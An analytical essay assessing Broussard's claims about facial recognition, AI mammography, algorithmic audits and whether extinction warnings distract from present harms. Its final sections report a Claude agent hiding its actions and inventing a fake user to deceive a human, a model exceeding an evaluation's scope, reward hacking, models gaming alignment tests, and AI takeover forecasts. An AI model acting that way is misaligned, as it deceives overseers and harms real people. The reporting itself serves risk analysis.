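The usual evidence of racial bias in this technology is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which Broussard discusses in her book. Marketplace says it found that the technology misidentified dark-skinned women more than a third of the time and light-skinned men less than 1% of the time. "Misidentified" is misleading, because the study tested commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's, and the errors were wrong guesses about gender. The study showed that large companies were selling products that worked badly on darker faces, but it did not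 measure how often software confuses one person with another.

In a 2019 report on 189 facial recognition algorithms, Patrick Grother and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, found that many falsely matched African and East Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as Eastern European ones. The algorithms with the smallest gaps were also among the most accurate. In later rounds of NIST's tests, the best algorithms found the right person in a large collection of mugshots more than 99% of the time. Broussard's remark to Corbyn that the technology "isn't very effective" is therefore too sweeping a description of the software. But mugshots are posed and well lit, while police often start with a blurred frame from a security camera.

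*Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that Detroit, which settled in June 2024, agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and accept new rules. The ACLU of Michigan lists the main rules. Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result or a lineup that directly follows one. They may not hold such a lineup without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city must also review every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. *It didn't make sense at all* (Michigan Public, 2024) adds that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used the technology.

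Detroit had already tightened its rules once after arresting Williams. Under that earlier policy, officers could treat a match only as a tip, yet they arrested two more people on false matches, Metro Times reported. All three were Black. According to a 2024 letter from the ACLU of Maryland, police in most known cases had received a warning that a match was not enough and arrested an innocent person anyway. This supports Broussard's point to MIT Technology Review that police are no better at using technology than anybody else.

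The new rules are better than a warning because they forbid the specific step that turns a lookalike into a suspect. But the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls police use of face recognition in any form "deeply problematic", and describes the agreement as the best available practice for police forces that insist on using the technology. Whether a ban would be better depends partly on how many crimes face recognition helps solve, and Broussard gives no figures for that in these interviews.

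### The AI that read her mammograms

Broussard's breast cancer was found after a routine mammogram in late 2019. She later saw a note in her medical chart that an AI had also read the scan. Nobody had told her that it would, and she couldn't find out whose AI it was or what it had found. Her surgeon thought the AI reading was pointless because the cancer was obvious. After she recovered, she decided to run her scans through an open-source model that Krzysztof Geras, a colleague at New York University, had built and described with others in *High-Resolution Breast Cancer Screening with Multi-View Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017).

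The model found nothing on the first attempt because Broussard had used a screenshot from her online chart, and it needed a sharper image in a different format. The imaging company would send the originals only on a CD, so she bought a CD drive. With the proper files, the model marked the right area and gave it a malignancy score of 0.213 on a scale from zero to one. This seemed low to her for a disease that could have killed her, but Geras said it was high. The score isn't a percentage chance of cancer. Somebody has to set the threshold for concern, which Geras remembered as lower than 0.2.

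Broussard had expected something more like a doctor's opinion based on her whole medical record. Instead, she told The Markup, the model drew a circle on "a single flat image" and produced a number. The model does combine several views, as the title of the paper indicates. *Computers don't diagnose the same way that doctors do* (Zaringhalam, 2024) summarises a lecture in which she stressed that the output was a prediction and not a diagnosis.

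That is correct, but a radiologist doesn't diagnose cancer from a screening mammogram either. The radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for further tests, which supply the diagnosis. The fair comparison is between the model and that decision. An experiment on one woman with a known cancer can't be used to make that comparison, because it can't measure how often the model misses tumours or raises false alarms.

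Broussard's doubts extended beyond this experiment. She told Corbyn in 2023 that AI in medicine "doesn't work particularly well". In Marketplace's *Would you trust a cancer screening by artificial intelligence?* (2024), she said people had been trying to detect cancer with computers since the 1990s and "it hasn't been successful in all that time".

Broussard was right about the older mammography programs. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems of the early 2000s produced too many false marks and, in one large study, made screening worse on some measures. But engineers told those programs which features to look for, whereas newer ones learn the features from large collections of labelled scans. Broussard treats the two as one long failure, much as she treated the disappointment with rule-based AI in her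 first book as a failure of general AI.

The best test of the newer method is a Swedish trial called MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program assessed each scan first, assigned it to one radiologist or two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them. The AI had a bigger role in this trial than in the practice Broussard described to Marketplace, in which doctors usually see the AI's result only after entering their own.

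*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000). The false-positive rate was almost the same, and the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed anyone, so finding more is not automatically good. A more telling measure is the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, so the trial shows that AI support was not meaningfully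 worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

These results make Broussard's February 2024 verdict out of date, and it was already doubtful when she gave it because MASAI's interim analysis had come out in 2023. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the analysis covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

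Some of her other claims have held up well. In 2023 she told Marketplace that she was optimistic about AI assisting doctors but not about AI replacing them, and in MASAI at least one radiologist still read every scan. Ciurescu and colleagues reached the same position after reviewing 26 studies. Broussard had also cited a study in which models that were accurate at one hospital failed on scans from another. The reviewers concluded that each screening programme should test a system locally before using it, because accuracy varied so much between studies. When they pooled MASAI with two other prospective trials, the gain in detection shrank to 13%, and the range of uncertainty included no gain. A trial at four sites in southwest Sweden also cannot show how well such software works for Black women in the United States.

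Broussard also objects to AI in cancer care for a reason no trial can refute. She said on *Bias in Healthcare AI* (2024), a Breastcancer.org podcast, that she doesn't want more of it because she wants a medical professional to talk to her and help her through it. She suspects that insurers like the technology because it lets them avoid paying doctors, which is reasonable, since 44% fewer readings is a large saving. But a hospital can use AI to read scans and still have a doctor explain the diagnosis.

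### Audits, disclosure and refusal

Broussard's favourite remedy is the algorithmic audit. A company can audit its own system, or outsiders can infer how it works from its inputs and outputs. She advises companies to audit their own systems to avoid being audited by journalists. *Gender Shades*, an outside audit, led to improvements. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported in 2019 that all three companies it studied had reduced their errors, most of all for darker-skinned women.

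Outside audits are hard to arrange, however. Lighthouse Reports and its partners made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city that gave them its code and model. It refused to share the training data and sent a file of charts summarising it instead. The reporters found the real records in that file's source code, where the city had left them by accident. The city could have audited the model much more easily itself. Its programmers had written a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular age or gender, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. If such checks typically go unused, voluntary audits won't be enough.

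An auditor also has to choose a definition of fairness. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, which Broussard regards as the pioneering work of this kind, compared errors and found that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The Rotterdam reporters didn't have the outcome data for that comparison, so they looked at how often the model flagged each group. A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other, and we can't decide mathematically which test matters more.

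Broussard also wants the public to understand computing well enough to challenge bad decisions. But people can't challenge a computer's part in a decision if they don't know a computer was involved. Auditors found that Rotterdam's welfare recipients had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and Broussard learned that AI had been used in her own care only because she read the small print. Detroit's duty to inform defence lawyers may help a wrongly accused person more than a general education in algorithms would.

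Her most drastic remedy is to refuse some uses. She likes the European Union's approach of sorting uses by risk. Unlocking a phone with your face is low-risk, because you can type a passcode if it fails, but identifying suspects is high-risk. In the lecture that Zaringhalam describes, she went further and said AI suits limited, low-stakes, mundane tasks. MASAI counts against a rule based on stakes alone, since few errors are more serious than missing a cancer. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone has shown that the system improves the decision, and whether a person is likely to catch its mistakes. Either test would justify Rotterdam's decision to stop.

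These remedies fit the harms from chatbots less well. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. The complaints allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to the same article. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

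In her 2024 lecture, Broussard discussed auditing language models and warned that their answers could be inaccurate and cause significant harm in some settings. But these allegations are mainly about what a chatbot told particular people rather than how it treated one group compared with another. An auditor investigating them would have to compare error rates and also read long conversations, many of them private.

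## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

If warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms, then since 2023 the public should have worried less about bias and surveillance than it would have without them, or journalists should have covered those harms less, foundations should have spent less on them, or lawmakers should have passed fewer rules against them. Evidence that extinction got more attention wouldn't be enough to show this, because that attention could have come from subjects unrelated to AI.

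### Three experiments on public concern

The most direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

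One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. Only the third study asked for all three ratings.

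The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim were right, ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms should have fallen. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase could be due to chance after the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

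In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which was indistinguishable from no change. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study makes a drop of more than 0.2 points unlikely. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence a little, but a large effect on individual readers looks improbable.

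A bigger limitation is that a participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off it. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor substitute for following months of news. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich announcement that public debate should not be "either-or", which is good advice regardless of the experiments' results.

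Talk of extinction may not even hold the public's attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

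### Searches, grants, summits and laws

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as evidence that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But Bender's main complaint was about regulators, and a survey of newspaper readers can't measure lobbying or who sets the agenda of a summit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) fairly states the critics' reply that the experiments count against the claim that individuals are distracted, but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

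Google searches give rough evidence from outside the laboratory. After the warnings of spring 2023, people searched for Bender, Gebru and other AI ethics researchers about as often as before, or more often, and searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" grew. Bender also gained Twitter followers faster. Copyright may be an exception, since searches for it tended to dip when searches about existential risk rose, but people look up copyright for many reasons. But ChatGPT made everything to do with AI more popular, so interest in bias might have grown even faster without the warnings.

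Philanthropic giving also offers little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur Foundations, two major funders of AI ethics, made large grants to groups that included Gebru's DAIR and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. On 1 November that year, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they didn't say over how many years. Open Philanthropy, long the largest private funder of AI safety, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple would probably not have spent that money on work such as auditing welfare algorithms if they hadn't funded AI safety, so most of it was not taken from AI ethics.

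The critics have a better case on government spending. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became its AI Safety Institute. That October the government offered up to £400,000 for projects to reduce bias in AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Britain's data protection and equality regulators also deal with bias and have their own budgets. But in February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said its work would not focus on bias.

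The critics can also point to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the 2024 article *Big bang, low bar*, officials had by then discussed existential risk in the White House and 10 Downing Street. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. More than a hundred trade unions, charities and experts signed an open letter complaining that the summit marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked in London that week whether it isn't existential for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

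The organisers replied that existing national and international processes were best placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That is sensible for a summit, since a city's welfare algorithm is mostly a domestic problem, but it helps only if governments address such problems at home. Some British politicians resisted the new emphasis. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out a catastrophe.

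The laws of the period mostly cover both kinds of harm. President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Buolamwini had warned that month that emphasizing hypothetical existential harms shifts money and legislative attention away from existing ones. She still called the order "quite comprehensive".

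The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly combines strict rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing with a requirement that makers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce large-scale risks. Lawmakers added that requirement after the first draft, and kept the rules on discrimination when they did.

Environmental policy is an imperfect parallel. Over the past three decades, the share of deaths due to air pollution has fallen in richer countries while worry about climate change has grown, so that worry doesn't seem to have ruined efforts against air pollution. But burning less coal helps with both problems, whereas few measures against a superintelligence would have fixed Rotterdam's welfare model.

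In some places, both concerns lost attention. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its provisions on bias and dangerous models. At the AI Action Summit in Paris a month later, policymakers moved away from existential risk, according to *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. Governments talked mainly about investment and economic competition rather than bias, and these topics may compete with AI ethics for attention more than AI safety ever did.

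### If the danger is real

If warnings of extinction do draw some attention from present harms, whether this is bad depends on how likely extinction is. People object to a fire alarm interrupting a meeting only if they think there is no fire. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is far worse than any harm on Broussard's list.

The arithmetic doesn't settle everything, because somebody has to justify the 1%, and attention is worth little if nothing can reduce the risk. But most people who call extinction a distraction think the risk is negligible. They aren't weighing 80 million expected deaths against biased mortgage decisions, and if they're right about the risk, they hardly need the argument about distraction. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, at least addresses the right question, by re-examining each step in the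 argument from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment (misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend).

The Brookings commentary, published in July 2025, makes the most careful case for putting urgent harms first. It grants that misalignment is a real and unsolved problem. Its example is an agent trained to collect points in a computer race, which learned to circle endlessly collecting them instead of finishing. Such a mistake does limited damage in a narrow system but could do unlimited damage in a superintelligent one, so AI laboratories must eventually address the extreme risks. But the commentary argues that there is "still plenty of time" and that policymakers, with limited resources, should spend most of their effort on more urgent problems.

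Brookings had reasonable evidence that artificial general intelligence was far off. In one survey, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. But the conclusion that there was "plenty of time" also depended on the claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

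This claim did not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's statement that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without its premise about time, the Brookings argument becomes a fairly good case for working on extreme risks now.

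Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In a series of lectures in Toronto that November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and people who want to stop them are as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and that even if they didn't, humans would no longer decide their own future.

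An OpenAI board member put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies keep developing AI as fast as they can. He put it at about 10% for the next year alone, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He had written when he joined the board that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

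These numbers are one expert's judgement, and nobody has a formula for calculating them. However, Christiano did point to recent behaviour. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports his account of a Claude agent that tried to hide what it had done during a security test and invented a second user to help deceive a human. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that its model went beyond the intended scope of that evaluation in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Such behaviour is far from a takeover, but it is hard to call it imaginary.

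METR's October review is slightly more reassuring. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as their best guess, mainly because the models of July 2026 weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They thought the company's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

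Christiano and METR can both be right, because METR was judging the models of one month and Christiano was forecasting three years. But reassurance based on what models can't do is no longer valid once they can do it. In 2023, Broussard's denial of an existential risk "right now" was better supported than her talk of an "imaginary future".

### Shared remedies and remaining conflicts

People who disagree about extinction often want similar rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. She wants the evidence made public so that others can judge it. Broussard makes much the same demand of the companies that sell algorithms to banks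 and hospitals.

Auditors on both sides also depend on evidence controlled by the organisation they are examining. Rotterdam refused to give reporters its training data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The company also had the right to veto the October review, though it removed nothing from it. A law that gave auditors access to evidence and let them publish would help with both welfare algorithms and frontier models.

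Liability partly addresses both present harms and the risk of extinction. A company that must pay for the harm its products do has a reason to test them for discrimination and for dangerous behaviour. But liability works badly against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. People who fear a catastrophe therefore also want controls before a model is trained or released.

Work on one problem can help with the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI may make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer believe their public health officials will cope badly with an engineered pandemic. Brookings says research on misalignment in today's models may provide clues to controlling much stronger ones.

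The two concerns still compete for scarce technical staff and lawmakers' time where their remedies differ. A halt to training larger models would not have helped Robert Williams, for example, and a ban on police face recognition would not stop an AI agent from deceiving its supervisors.

Extinction risk and present harms may compete most directly when politicians bargain over legislation. According to Mowshowitz, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would have set federal rules on dangerous models and overridden significant parts of state law. If Congress gave up state protections against discrimination or harmful chatbots to get a law about catastrophes, efforts to prevent catastrophes would clearly be crowding out efforts to address present harms. Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about extinction, doubted that the bill was better than nothing, because it would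 have overridden so much state law.
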